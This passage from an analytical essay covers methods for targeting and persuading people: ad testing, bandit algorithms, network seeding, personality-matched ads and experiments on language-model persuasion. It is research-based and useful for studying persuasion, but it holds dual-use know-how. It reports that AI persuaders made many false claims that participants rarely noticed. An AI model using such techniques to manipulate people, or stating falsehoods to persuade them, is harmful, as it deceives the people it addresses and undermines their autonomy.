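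The tests were small for such fine differences. With a yes-or-no question and 348 people per group, the difference between two groups has a standard error of 3.8 points, more than seven times the standard deviation of the effects of the 2020 adverts for lower offices. Campaigns got more precision by asking for answers on a scale from 0 to 10, but some of their adverts must still have come out on top by chance.

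Testing can still be a good investment. Suppose a Senate campaign has $1 million and, as Hewitt and colleagues assume, pays $15,000 to produce an advert, $2.50 per person to test it and $200 in airtime per extra vote. If it makes one advert and spends the rest on airtime, it gains about 4,900 votes. If it makes five and tests each on 1,000 people, it has $912,500 left for airtime. The best of five adverts is on average 1.16 standard deviations better than the mean. If the test results correlate at 0.5 with the true effects, the advert that wins the test should be about 30% better than average, and the campaign gains about 5,900 votes.

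Hewitt and colleagues simulated many such choices and concluded that a campaign should spend about 10–13% of its media budget on testing. That share would rise to 13–17% if adverts varied twice as much, and fall to zero if they were nearly identical. The benefits go mainly to rich campaigns, which can spread the cost of testing over more airtime, so the researchers expect experiments to increase the influence of money in elections.

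All this assumes that an advert that does 50% better in a survey also does 50% better on television. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* reports that effects in surveys are about 100 times as large as effects in the field. The survey measures opinions immediately after people watch an advert they might otherwise have ignored. Some adverts may lose more of their effect outside the survey than others, so the campaign may pay to find an advert that works best in the survey but not on television.

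### Language models that write the messages

Language models make new scripts easy to write, but testing each one takes as many people as before. At 5,000 people per script, testing 1,000 scripts properly would take 5 million people. The benefit of adding more scripts also declines quickly. If scripts' true effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of 100 is on average 1.25 points above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is 1.6 points above. Simulated respondents could screen out some of the weaker scripts if they react enough like real people.

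A bandit can need fewer tests if it chooses among only a few types of message and leaves the wording to a language model. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) describes a trial of such a system with real users. A contextual bandit used Thompson sampling to pick the type of message, and the language model then wrote a personal version. Users accepted these messages about as readily as ones for which the language model had also chosen the type. The combined system was easier to monitor because the researchers could see which types it chose most often. But every message was new, so a type might have done well because of a few well-written messages. Standard bandit theory assumes a fixed set of options and does not cover this.

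According to the University of Chicago's *Response Adaptive Experiments*, Molly Offer-Westort has run social media experiments to find out which information to show to which vaccine-hesitant people. This related work does not use generated text.

Another approach trains the language model itself on the results. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a method in which one model explains why some tweets are more persuasive than others, and a small model trains on those explanations. The small model became more persuasive than models such as GPT-4. This uses scarce data much better than testing each message separately, because what the model learns from one pair of tweets can improve everything it writes later.

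*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) replaces human participants with a language model. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, to train models to persuade a small version of Llama 3.1. The Llama model output its opinion on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". Larger models were more persuasive, especially when they could adapt their strategy during the exchange. This kind of loop can run millions of tests overnight, but the persuading model may learn to exploit quirks of Llama. An argument that always works on a small language model may not persuade someone who is afraid of needles.

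### When the algorithm learns the wrong thing

A bandit needs quick feedback, and the quickest is usually a click. Suppose the authority sends two kinds of email. Out of every 10,000 people, a frightening one gets 800 clicks and 20 extra vaccinations, while a plain reminder gets 500 clicks and 60 extra vaccinations. If the algorithm counts clicks, then after a typical 500 emails of each kind it will send the frightening one to about 97% of the next batch. More data will push that share closer to 100%. The same problem affects less crude substitutes for the outcome, such as how people say they feel about a donation or whether they accept a message about exercise. The authority can check for it by following a random sample of people until spring and comparing their vaccinations with their clicks.

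If the authority waits for the real outcome and people take six weeks to get vaccinated after a call, it may have made most of its calls before it has any results to learn from. But it doesn't need to update often. Li and colleagues found that two or three updates were enough to get close to the best possible accuracy, and in simulations by Offer-Westort and colleagues, the largest gain in precision came from having two batches instead of one. So the authority could call 20,000 people in September, study the results in November, and use them to plan the other 80,000 calls.

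Opinion may also change during the experiment. Suppose scripts A and B are equally good, and 4% of people book after hearing either one in October. In November, news of an outbreak raises the booking rate to 12% for both. The authority makes 1,000 calls a month and splits them equally in October, but B has a lucky start, so the authority uses it for 900 of the November calls. On average, A then ends with about 32 bookings from 600 calls, or 5.3%, and B with 128 from 1,400, or 9.1%. B looks far better only because the authority used it more in the month when people were more willing to book. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Adaptive Experimental Design* recommends assigning some people in every period by a fixed rule, so that researchers can detect this problem and correct for it.

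Estimates from a bandit can be wrong even if opinion never changes. *Errata for Adaptive Experimental Design* discusses an example with two messages that each work half the time. Each message goes to one person, and Thompson sampling then chooses which message a third person gets. Averaged over all possible outcomes, each message's observed success rate is 45.8%, below the true 50%. A message that fails at first is less likely to be tried again, so its low rate tends to stand, while one that succeeds at first is more likely to be tried again, which tends to bring its rate back down. With an equal split, the average would be exactly 50%.

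Analysts can correct this by weighting each result by 1 divided by the probability that the person would get that message. Someone who heard script A after having a 2% chance of getting it then counts 50 times. This removes the bias, but a single unusual person can swing the estimate, which is why the minimum-wage experiment measured its leading wording less precisely than an equal split would have. The authority also has to record the probabilities as it assigns messages. Swayable adjusted its assignment probabilities during the 2020 tests and did not save them, so Hewitt and colleagues had to check indirectly that the groups were comparable.

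## Allocating money and human effort

So far the authority has had 100,000 calls to give out and nothing else. In practice it would have a sum of money and several ways to spend it. Its problem is to choose whom to contact, and how, so that the total of

uplift × value

over everyone it contacts is as large as possible, while the total cost stays within the budget. The value is how much the authority cares about a particular person's vaccination. To begin with, suppose every vaccination counts the same.

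The budget is £200,000. A call costs £2 and a text costs 5p. A text raises the vaccination rate by 0.5 percentage points in each of the four groups from the authority's experiment.

| Option | Effect | Cost per extra vaccination |
|---|---|---|
| Text anyone | 0.5 points | £10 |
| Call group B | 6 points | £33 |
| Call group C | 2 points | £100 |

Calls to group A gain nothing and calls to group D do harm, so neither is worth paying for. The authority should buy the cheapest vaccinations first, which come from texts. A text is a twelfth as effective as a call to group B but costs a fortieth as much. Texting all 1,000,000 adults costs £50,000 and gains 5,000 vaccinations. The other £150,000 pays for 75,000 calls to group B, which gain another 4,500. The total is 9,500, compared with 6,000 if all the money goes on calls to group B.

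The ranking changes if some vaccinations matter more than others. If people in group C are frailer, and the authority counts each of their vaccinations as four of group B's, then calling C costs £25 per unit of value and ranks above calling B. The weight of four is a judgement about whose health matters most, so no experiment can determine it.

Buying the cheapest option first can fail when an option is all or nothing. Suppose a television campaign costs £190,000 and gains 9,700 vaccinations, at about £20 each. If the authority texts everyone first, it can't afford the campaign. It would do better to buy the campaign and spend what is left on 200,000 texts, for a total of 10,700 vaccinations.

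These totals also assume that effects add up. Hrnjic and Tomczak point out that the costs of several nudges to one person add up while the benefits diminish. If a text has no effect on someone who also gets a call, the plan of texts and calls gains 9,125 vaccinations instead of 9,500. The authority could recover about 100 of the 375 lost vaccinations if it stopped texting the people it phones and spent the savings on more calls. Hrnjic and Tomczak also warn that people who know they are being nudged may adapt until the nudge stops working, so an effect measured in September may be too high for November.

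### Deciding whom to call each week

A campaign that lasts several months has to make this decision repeatedly, and people change in the meantime. Maria may intend to book in October but have forgotten by November. A *restless bandit* models this. Each person is an option, as each message was in an ordinary bandit, but a person's state can change whether or not anyone calls them.

The best-tested example comes from ARMMAN, an Indian charity that sends automated voice messages about health to pregnant women and new mothers. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 22% of the women drop out within three months. Health workers can phone a few hundred women a week to encourage them to keep listening. The system counts a woman as engaged in any week she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. It then needs four probabilities for her: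 the chances that she will be engaged next week with and without a call, both if she is engaged now and if she isn't.

Suppose that Asha and Meena have both stopped listening, and that the health worker has time to phone only one of them. The probabilities are invented:

| | Asha | Meena |
|---|---|---|
| Starts listening again next week without a call | 50% | 5% |
| Starts listening again next week after a call | 90% | 35% |
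| Once listening, continues the following week without a call | 60% | 95% |
| Extra weeks of listening from one call | 0.4 | 3 |

The health worker should phone Meena, even though the call would raise Asha's chance of listening that week by more (40 percentage points, compared with 30 for Meena). Asha often starts and stops listening, so her chance of listening in any week is only 10 points higher if she listened the week before. The benefit of calling her shrinks to a tenth each week, and its total is 0.4 + 0.04 + 0.004 + …, or about 0.44 extra weeks of listening. Meena tends to keep doing what she did the week before, so nine-tenths of the benefit remains each week, and the total is 0.3 + 0.27 + 0.243 + …, or 3 extra weeks.

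The *Whittle index* extends this reasoning to plans with later calls. It uses an imaginary payment to the charity for each week it doesn't call a woman. Her index is the smallest payment that would make not calling her this week as good as calling her. Each week, staff call the women with the highest indices. This doesn't always give the best possible plan, but a computer can calculate each woman's index separately, whereas finding the best plan for thousands of women at once would take far too long.

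In *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021), Mate, Madaan and colleagues tested the method on 23,003 women, divided at random into three groups. One group got no extra calls. In each of the other two, staff phoned about 225 women a week for seven weeks, in order of enrolment in one group and in order of the index in the other. Because the researchers had too little data on any one woman to estimate her probabilities, they sorted 4,238 earlier participants into 40 clusters by behaviour and used details such as age, education and income to match each new woman to a cluster.

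Failure was measured as the fall in the number of engaged women since the start, added up over the weeks, and came to 1,944 in the group without calls. Calling by index reduced it by 32.0%, and calling in order of enrolment by 5.2%. Each call therefore added about 0.4 weeks of listening during the trial when women were chosen by index, and 0.06 when they were called in order of enrolment. If the index calls had no effect, a difference this large from the uncalled group would occur by chance about 4% of the time. For the difference between the two calling methods, the figure is about 10%, so the evidence that the algorithm did better than enrolment order is weaker than the gap between 32.0% and 5.2% suggests.

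A later trial with 9,000 women compared two ways of training the model. The original method makes the predictions as accurate as possible and then computes the indices. *Decision-focused learning* adjusts the model so that the resulting calls do as much good as possible, even if some predictions get worse. GOAL applied much the same principle to charity letters. According to Verma and colleagues, the original method reduced the drop in engagement by 10% and decision-focused learning reduced it by 31%.

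Boehmer, Nair and colleagues (2024) reanalysed that trial in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation*. Comparing whole groups gives a noisy estimate of the calls' effect, because the groups include many women whom nobody phoned. The researchers therefore compared the women who were due a call with those in the control group whom the algorithm would have picked. Even then, they could not establish that the original method's calls helped on average, and the result for the new method was borderline. Calls made in the first few weeks clearly helped. Later calls had less time to work, and they probably went to women who had less to gain, since staff had phoned 60% of the women by the end.

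ARMMAN has used the system, which has served more than 350,000 women, since April 2022. Listening is only a means to the charity's goal of healthier mothers and babies. In *Beyond Listenership*, Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 34,453 women into a group eligible for calls and a control group, then surveyed some of the women the algorithm had picked from each group. In the first two of three cohorts, 30.6% of the women who had taken a call were still taking calcium pills after giving birth, compared with 24.4% of the controls. For iron pills the figures were 28.3% and 23.4%, a difference that could more easily be due to chance.

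Most of the other questions showed no clear difference, and neither did the third cohort. With more than 20 questions, chance alone would produce about one significant result on average. One apparent success was that more women knew their baby's birth weight, but the survey counted only weights of 2.5 kg or more as correct, so a mother who accurately remembered a lower weight was not counted as knowing it. The researchers also left out women who hadn't answered the health worker's call, but could not do the same for the controls. Women who answer may also be more careful about taking pills. Dasgupta and colleagues matched the groups by index, which reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it.

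### Choosing well-connected people

People also influence each other, which the calculations so far have left out. If the authority persuades Maria, she may persuade her brother. Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2003), in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*, asked which people a campaign should start with to spread its message as far as possible. In one of their models, each newly persuaded person gets a single chance to persuade each friend, and succeeds with a fixed probability.

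Hsiao and Christakis (2026) warn that targeting the people with the most ties may fail when those people are clustered together, because they know many of the same people. Suppose two popular people know the same ten others, and a third person knows six people whom neither of them knows. The two popular people can reach ten others between them, while one of them and the third person can reach 16.

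Checking every combination is impossible, since there are about 10²³ ways to choose ten people from 1,000. Kempe and colleagues used a *greedy* method instead. It simulates the spread many times, picks the person who persuades the most others on average, then repeatedly adds the person who raises that average the most. They proved that the result is at least about 63% as good as the best possible choice.

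The proof depends on diminishing returns. If all the coins are tossed in advance, we know which friendships will pass the message on. People are persuaded if a chain of these friendships connects them to someone in the starting group. Adding Maria to the group gains only the people who are reached by her chains and by nobody else's. The larger the group already is, the fewer such people there are.

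Suppose the best ten people would persuade 1,000 between them. At least one of the ten must be able to persuade 100 alone, so the first greedy pick persuades at least 100. If it persuades exactly 100, adding the best ten would gain at least another 900, so one of them must add at least 90, and the second pick does at least as well. Each pick closes at least a tenth of the remaining gap to 1,000. After ten picks, the gap is at most 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the original 1,000. For larger groups this limit approaches 1/e, or 37%, so the greedy picks persuade at least 63% as many people as the best group would.

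The guarantee fails if returns don't diminish. Suppose Maria will get vaccinated only after half her friends have. Persuading the first few friends doesn't change her decision, but persuading the one who brings the total to half does. Kempe and colleagues showed that when everyone has a fixed threshold like this, no fast method can guarantee any useful share of the best result, on the standard assumption that some problems have no fast solution. Their method also requires a map of who knows whom and the probability that the message passes along each friendship, and a health authority has neither.

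Wilder, Onasch-Vera and colleagues (2020), in *Clinical trial of an AI-augmented intervention for HIV prevention*, tested CHANGE, a system that chooses peer leaders using incomplete information about a social network. The trial involved 713 homeless young people at three drop-in centres in an American city. CHANGE needed interviews about friendships with only about a fifth of the participants, half of them chosen at random and the other half chosen at random from the friends of the first half. It then looked for a group of leaders who would spread messages well whatever the probability that one friend would pass a message to another. It chose them in several rounds because only about half of those invited were likely to come. The leaders had four hours of training and spent three months encouraging their friends to use condoms and get tested.

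The researchers compared peer leaders chosen by CHANGE with leaders chosen for their popularity and with no peer leaders. After adjusting for differences between the groups, they estimated that CHANGE reduced the odds of anal sex without a condom in the previous month by 31%, with a confidence interval of 2% to 51%. The estimated reduction from choosing the most popular people was 20%, which was not statistically significant. Chance could easily explain the difference between the two estimates, so the trial doesn't show that the algorithm chose better leaders. CHANGE may still have been cheaper, since choosing the most popular people involved surveying the whole network.

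The trial's effective sample size was also smaller than its 713 participants. Peer leaders affect everyone around them, so the researchers had to assign whole groups rather than individuals, and there were only nine groups. Participants reported their own outcomes, and 42% of them missed the three-month survey.

An even simpler method is to ask random people to name their friends and pick one of each person's friends at random. Friends chosen this way have more friends than average, because popular people appear on more lists. In a village where one woman knows nine others and they know only her, people have 1.8 friends on average. A random friend of a random villager has 8.2 on average, because nine times out of ten that friend is the woman.

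*Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments* (Airoldi and Christakis, 2024) tested whether choosing households through friends helps health advice spread, in 176 Honduran villages with 24,702 participants. Health workers visited some households for 22 months to give advice on pregnancy and newborn care. Villages were randomly assigned the share of households to be visited, from none to all, and whether those households were chosen at random or through friends. When households were chosen through friends, health workers needed to visit fewer of them to reach a given level of uptake across the village. Knowledge spread more easily than behaviour, and some effects reached friends of friends. Of the 117 outcomes, 18 showed a significant effect on people who got no visits. About six would be expected by chance at the usual threshold, so most of the 18 are probably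 real, but most outcomes did not detectably spread.

A network can spread only the changes that the visits produce. Oles, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change*, studied 99 of the same villages and found that parents offered visits were 16.4% more likely to have their newborn checked at a health facility within three days. Some other newborn care also improved, but the visits had no significant effect on various other practices.

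Other evidence on choosing people through their friends is mixed. Medical Xpress (2015) described an earlier Honduran trial as producing a cascade of behaviour change. According to Wilder and colleagues, that trial found little or no advantage over random selection, depending on the outcome, and a later statistical analysis concluded that such methods brought no measurable improvement. They also cite theoretical work in which recruiting a few more people at random can beat mapping the network. If a map of friendships cost the health authority £20,000, it would be worth buying only if it led to more than 600 extra vaccinations, the number that the same money could gain through calls to group B. The map might also become inaccurate. *Educational intervention can rewire village social networks*, a 2026 follow-up from the Honduras team listed by Human Nature Lab, concerns changes in friendships.

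### Leaving the choice to an advertising platform

An advertiser can avoid this work by giving an online platform an advert, a budget and a goal, such as bookings. The platform's software decides who sees the advert. It typically multiplies each advertiser's bid by the predicted chance that the person will respond, often adjusts the result for the quality of the advert, and shows the advert with the highest score. Suppose the authority bids £2 per booking and Maria has a 1% chance of booking after seeing its advert, which gives the advert a score of 2p. A shoe shop that bids £1 per sale, with a 3% chance of making one, scores 3p and gets the space.

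This system targets people who are likely to book, so by default it would favour group A, and the platform could credit the advert in its report with many bookings that people would have made anyway. Competition also affects who sees the advert. If toy shops bid heavily for young parents, the authority's advert will mostly reach other people, even if the authority never asked for that.

The same software can ruin an experiment. Suppose the authority tests a reminder against an advert about safety by randomly assigning half the audience to each. The platform still chooses who within each half sees the advert. Suppose also that the two adverts work equally well, so that 4% of older people and 1% of younger people book after seeing either one. If the platform chooses older people for 80% of the reminder's viewers but only 30% of the safety advert's, the booking rates will be 3.4% and 1.9%. The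 reminder will look nearly twice as good only because more of its viewers were older.

To measure whether an advert works, the platform can randomly withhold it from some people who would otherwise have seen it, and compare them with those who did. Boehmer and colleagues used the same idea when they looked for the women whom the algorithm would have called. Comparing two adverts is harder. The authority could compare bookings among everyone in each half, including people who saw no advert, but that measures the combined effect of each advert and the platform's choice of audience. This is enough to decide which advert to buy on that platform, but it doesn't show which one is more persuasive. The advert that did better there might do worse than the other if both were sent as letters.

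### From health advice to political beliefs

The Indian women had signed up for the messages and agreed to receive calls, and the young people in the HIV trial had agreed to take part. Wilder and colleagues found that the young people were much more willing to name their friends when researchers explained that a computer program would use the information to choose peer leaders. A campaign that hid its purpose couldn't give that explanation, so it might get a much worse map of people's friendships.

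ARMMAN's phone system also records every week whether each woman listened, and the restless bandit uses this to update her index. Political campaigns get far less feedback on what voters think. They could use opened emails or answered calls instead, but the Indian trials show that getting people's attention may not change their behaviour, even when they want the advice.

In the health trials, nobody was phoning the same women to tell them to stop listening. In an election, both sides may identify the same persuadable voters. If each calls the same 100,000 people and each call has an effect of 3 points, the two campaigns spend £400,000 between them and change nothing overall. The health trials also mostly measured whether people listened, remembered advice and looked after themselves or their babies. None involved trying to change anyone's mind about a party or a policy, so they provide no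 estimate of how well these methods would do that.

They are more relevant to people who already agree. A party's supporters can lose interest, forget to vote or stop donating, much as the women in India stopped listening. The party could use an index to decide which supporters its volunteers should ring first.

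## Tailoring the message to the person

Once a campaign knows whom to call, it has to decide what to say. The health authority could read everyone the same script, or it could talk to Maria about needles and to her brother about evening appointments. Writing 100,000 different scripts used to be far too expensive, but a language model can now write them cheaply. The authority needs to know how much more effective these would be than a good generic script.

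Experiments on tailoring seem to give very different results, partly because researchers compare tailored messages with different things. Suppose 50% of people in a group would get vaccinated without a phone call, 53% after a call using a script meant for somebody else, 56% after one using a good generic script and 57% after one using a tailored script. A researcher could truthfully report that the tailored script gains 7 points, 4 points or 1 point, depending on the comparison. A health authority deciding whether to tailor would otherwise use the generic script, so only the 1-point gain matters to its decision.

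### Adverts matched to personality

Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) ran three Facebook advertising campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people. In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, they reported that adverts matched to people's personalities led to up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases.

Facebook didn't let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers used Likes instead. From the myPersonality data, they picked pages whose fans scored unusually high or low on a trait. Fans of *Stargate*, for example, tended to be introverts. The first campaign, for a British beauty retailer, showed women adverts written for either introverts or extraverts. These are the purchases per 100,000 women reached:

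| | Introverted audience | Extraverted audience |
|---|---|---|
| Advert for introverts | 15.9 | 11.4 |
| Advert for extraverts | 8.1 | 14.4 |

Matching adverts led to 238 purchases and mismatched ones to 152, each from roughly 1.6 million women. That is 54% more, but only about 5 more purchases per 100,000 women. The gain was still worthwhile for the retailer, which paid about £8 in advertising per purchase with matching adverts and £10 to £16 with mismatched ones. Both kinds of advert got almost the same number of clicks, so the difference in purchases arose after women reached the shop's website.

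But a retailer that didn't tailor its adverts would show everyone the better of the two, which was the one for introverts. With audiences of equal size, that would produce 13.6 purchases per 100,000 women, compared with 15.1 from matching. The gain from matching is then 11%, rather than the 54% found by comparing matched with mismatched adverts, and could be due to chance.

The second campaign, for a crossword app, matched adverts to *openness*, the trait of preferring novelty to convention. Among people low in openness, 0.96% installed the app after seeing the advert designed for them and 0.41% after seeing the one for people high in openness. People high in openness installed the app slightly more often after seeing the mismatched advert (0.54%) than the matched one (0.48%), although this difference could easily be chance. The company would have done at least as well by showing everyone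 the advert for less open people.

The third campaign has the most realistic baseline, a game company's usual advert. That advert promised intense action, but its target audience was mostly introverted, so Matz and colleagues wrote one that offered a puzzle to wind down with after a hard day. Installs rose from 0.32% to 0.37% of people reached. Some of the increase may have come from the new advert being better for everybody, though the researchers present evidence that this doesn't explain all of it.

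Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018), in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, objected that these designs could not establish cause and effect. Matz and colleagues chose the adverts and the audiences, but Facebook's software decided who within each audience saw which advert, and it did not do so at random. Delivery was uneven in the crossword campaign. Among people low in openness, the matching advert reached 18,210 and the other advert reached 8,926.

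In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues accept that such software can bias field studies, but consider it unlikely to explain their results. A simple bias towards one advert or one audience would not explain why each audience in the beauty campaign bought more after seeing the advert matched to it. The software would have had to find better customers specifically for the matching pairs. But it is designed to find the right people for each advert, so the reply doesn't fully answer the objection.

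The effects could also be larger or smaller in an ordinary campaign. Matz and colleagues judged each person's personality from a single Like, so a more accurate prediction might make the effects larger. But they chose the Likes whose fans had the most extreme personalities, and most people are nearer the middle, so the effects might be smaller.

Later researchers used language models to write the adverts, but usually measured ratings or preferences rather than purchases. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports that people who scored one standard deviation higher on extraversion said they would pay $33 more for an iPhone after seeing an advert aimed at extraverts, though nobody had to buy the phone. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* describes studies in which people rated how persuasive they found political adverts. In an earlier meta-analysis,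 such ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with attitudes or intentions, so they account for about 17% of the variation. Warnings may not offer much protection. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, adverts matched to personality kept their advantage after a pop-up told people about the targeting.

Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, asked 400 people to choose between AI and human adverts written for the same personality. Participants chose the AI adverts 51.1% of the time, effectively a tie. In a second experiment, 800 people chose between adverts that had pictures and used general appeals, such as an expert's endorsement or a product's popularity. They chose the AI adverts 59.1% of the time. AI may therefore be better at general appeals than at matching personalities, but neither experiment compared a tailored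 advert with a generic one.

### The conflict over language models and personal data

The strongest result in favour of tailoring comes from *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), in which 820 people debated an issue online with either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent had personal information about the participant. GPT-4 with this information raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.7% (81.2% in the version published in 2025), compared with a human opponent who didn't have it.

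*Odds* are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. To convert an odds ratio R into percentage points, we need the chance p that it would have happened anyway:

new chance = R × p / (1 − p + R × p)

If someone has a 50% chance of ending an ordinary debate above a certain level of agreement, then with R = 1.812 that chance rises to 64.4%, a gain of about 14 points. The gain is 11 points from a starting chance of 20%, and 4 points from 5%.

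Other experiments found little or no gain from tailoring. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave participants' details to GPT-4 during the experiment so that it could write a political message for each of them. The messages were persuasive, but on average no more so than generic messages from the same model. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts caution that they tried only one model and one way of prompting it, and that better methods might find an advantage.

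In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. They tried three methods of tailoring. One put the participant's starting opinion, and the reasons for it, into the prompt. The other two used this information in training, along with nine other facts such as age and party. On average, personal data added 0.43 points on a 0–100 scale, with a margin of error of about 0.2, and no method added more than 1 point.

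Much of the conflict disappears when the baseline is the same. Compared with a human opponent, GPT-4 raised the odds of agreement by 21.3% without personal data, a difference that could be due to chance, and by 81.7% with them. The data therefore multiplied the odds by 1.817 / 1.213, or about 1.50. If the chance of agreement starts at 50%, GPT-4 raises it to 55% without personal data and 65% with them, so the data add about 10 percentage points.

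That figure can't be compared directly with 0.43 points because the two are on different scales. Multiplying the natural logarithm of an odds ratio by √3/π gives an approximate effect in standard deviations. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* uses this formula to convert the published result of 81.2% into 0.33 standard deviations. The ratio of 1.50 converts to 0.22 standard deviations, which is nearly 7 points if opinions on a scale from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 30.

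This estimate is very uncertain because there were only about 150 debates of each kind. If the results for each kind were about equally noisy, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 0.6 to 13 points. The bottom of that range is close to what Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025, so the two experiments contradict each other less than it appears from their headline figures. The larger experiment is far more precise.

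The format and the outcome measure may explain some of the remaining difference. In the debates, GPT-4 argued against participants in a structured contest, and participants reported their agreement on a five-point scale. *Successive Training Stages* used ten of the issues on which those debates had changed the most minds, but its participants read a text instead of debating. GPT-4's personalised texts were no more persuasive than neutral ones.

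A chatbot can also adapt to someone without having a profile of them. If Maria writes that she is afraid of needles, it can respond to that fear. Personal data help only with things she hasn't mentioned, which may be one reason they add so little to a conversation. In the 2025 experiments, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. However, the smaller experiments in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found no clear advantage for interactive exchanges over a single generic message.

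The average conversation in the 2025 experiments moved opinion by 9.4 points, so tailoring added about 5% to its effect. If tailoring did the same for the flu calls, the effect on group B would rise from 6 points to about 6.3, and 100,000 calls would produce roughly 270 more vaccinations, compared with 4,000 more from calling group B instead of group C. Tappin and colleagues' gains of up to 70% came from choosing between existing adverts with different arguments, which may differ from one another more than several versions written by one model.

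### When the message fits somebody else

Tailoring can also do harm. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments with about 650 people each. Participants read six short charity appeals and could donate part of a 10-cent bonus. Some appeals were generic, some fitted the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, and others fitted nearly the opposite profile. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see an appeal meant for young, left-leaning, non-religious women.

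Correct tailoring made appeals more effective in one experiment, and false tailoring made them less effective in the other. Appeals written by GPT-4.5 raised slightly more money than those written by people. The human writers were behavioural scientists in one experiment and members of the public in the other, so professional fundraisers might have done better.

The health authority would sometimes tailor a message wrongly. Suppose a correctly tailored script gains 0.5 points over the generic one, and a wrongly tailored one loses 1 point. Tailoring then helps on average only if the authority is right more than two-thirds of the time. A model that predicts extraversion with a correlation of 0.4 is right only 63% of the time, so its tailored scripts would do slightly worse than the generic one.

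These effects are invented, and most real mistakes would be smaller than reversing someone's profile, as in the charity experiment. Someone just on the introverted side of average may not mind a script for extraverts. The authority could also tailor the script only for people the model classifies with high confidence, and use the generic script for everyone else.

### What makes an AI more persuasive

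Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments also measured other ways of making an AI more persuasive:

| Change | Points added to the effect |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal data | 0.4 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train it | 1.6 |
| Telling it to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Picking its most persuasive replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o | 3.5 |

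The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies and the second model chose one. This made a small model that anyone can download at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size, so the gain of 3.5 points seems to have come from *post-training*, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a large body of text.

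Facts were more persuasive than psychological techniques. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The model was less persuasive when it appealed to the person's moral values, or used *deep canvassing* (asking about the person's experiences and listening without judging), than when it was simply told to be as persuasive as it could.

The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to rely on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. But the false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told another model to make up information, it produced more false claims but was no more persuasive. Falsehoods may be a by-product of producing so many claims so quickly.

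### AI against expert persuaders

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates from seven studies and found almost no difference in persuasiveness between large language models and humans (0.02 standard deviations). Only one of the 12 estimates involved personal data, so the analysis can't show whether tailoring helps. Seven of the estimates came from single messages rather than conversations, and five involved GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which are now very old models.

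Newer models do much better in conversation. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes with a partner who argued for a British policy, without knowing whether the partner was a person or an AI. The researchers prompted the AI models to persuade with information. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters helped to choose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

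| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion | AI's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coached debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them talk to the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their improvement could have been due to chance.

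The AI's main advantage seems to be how much it can write. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers made the AI's replies about as short and slow as the debaters', the number of claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The researchers changed length and speed together, so they can't tell which matters more.

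Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. These are correlations between group averages, and the groups also differed in other ways. But participants were clearly poor at spotting falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were false correlated only 0.05 with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up.

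An AI caller would lose most of its speed advantage on the phone, because reading 294 words aloud takes about two minutes. A health authority that uses the phone should therefore worry less about that advantage. The experiments used only text, and the researchers note that people may be more or less persuasive when they speak.

Conversations with AI can also change what people do. In another experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, professional canvassers increased the average donation by 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6, prompted to explain what a donation would achieve, increased it by 21 pence. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite election experiments, published by Lin and others in *Nature* in 2025, in which conversations with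 AI shifted voters' preferences.

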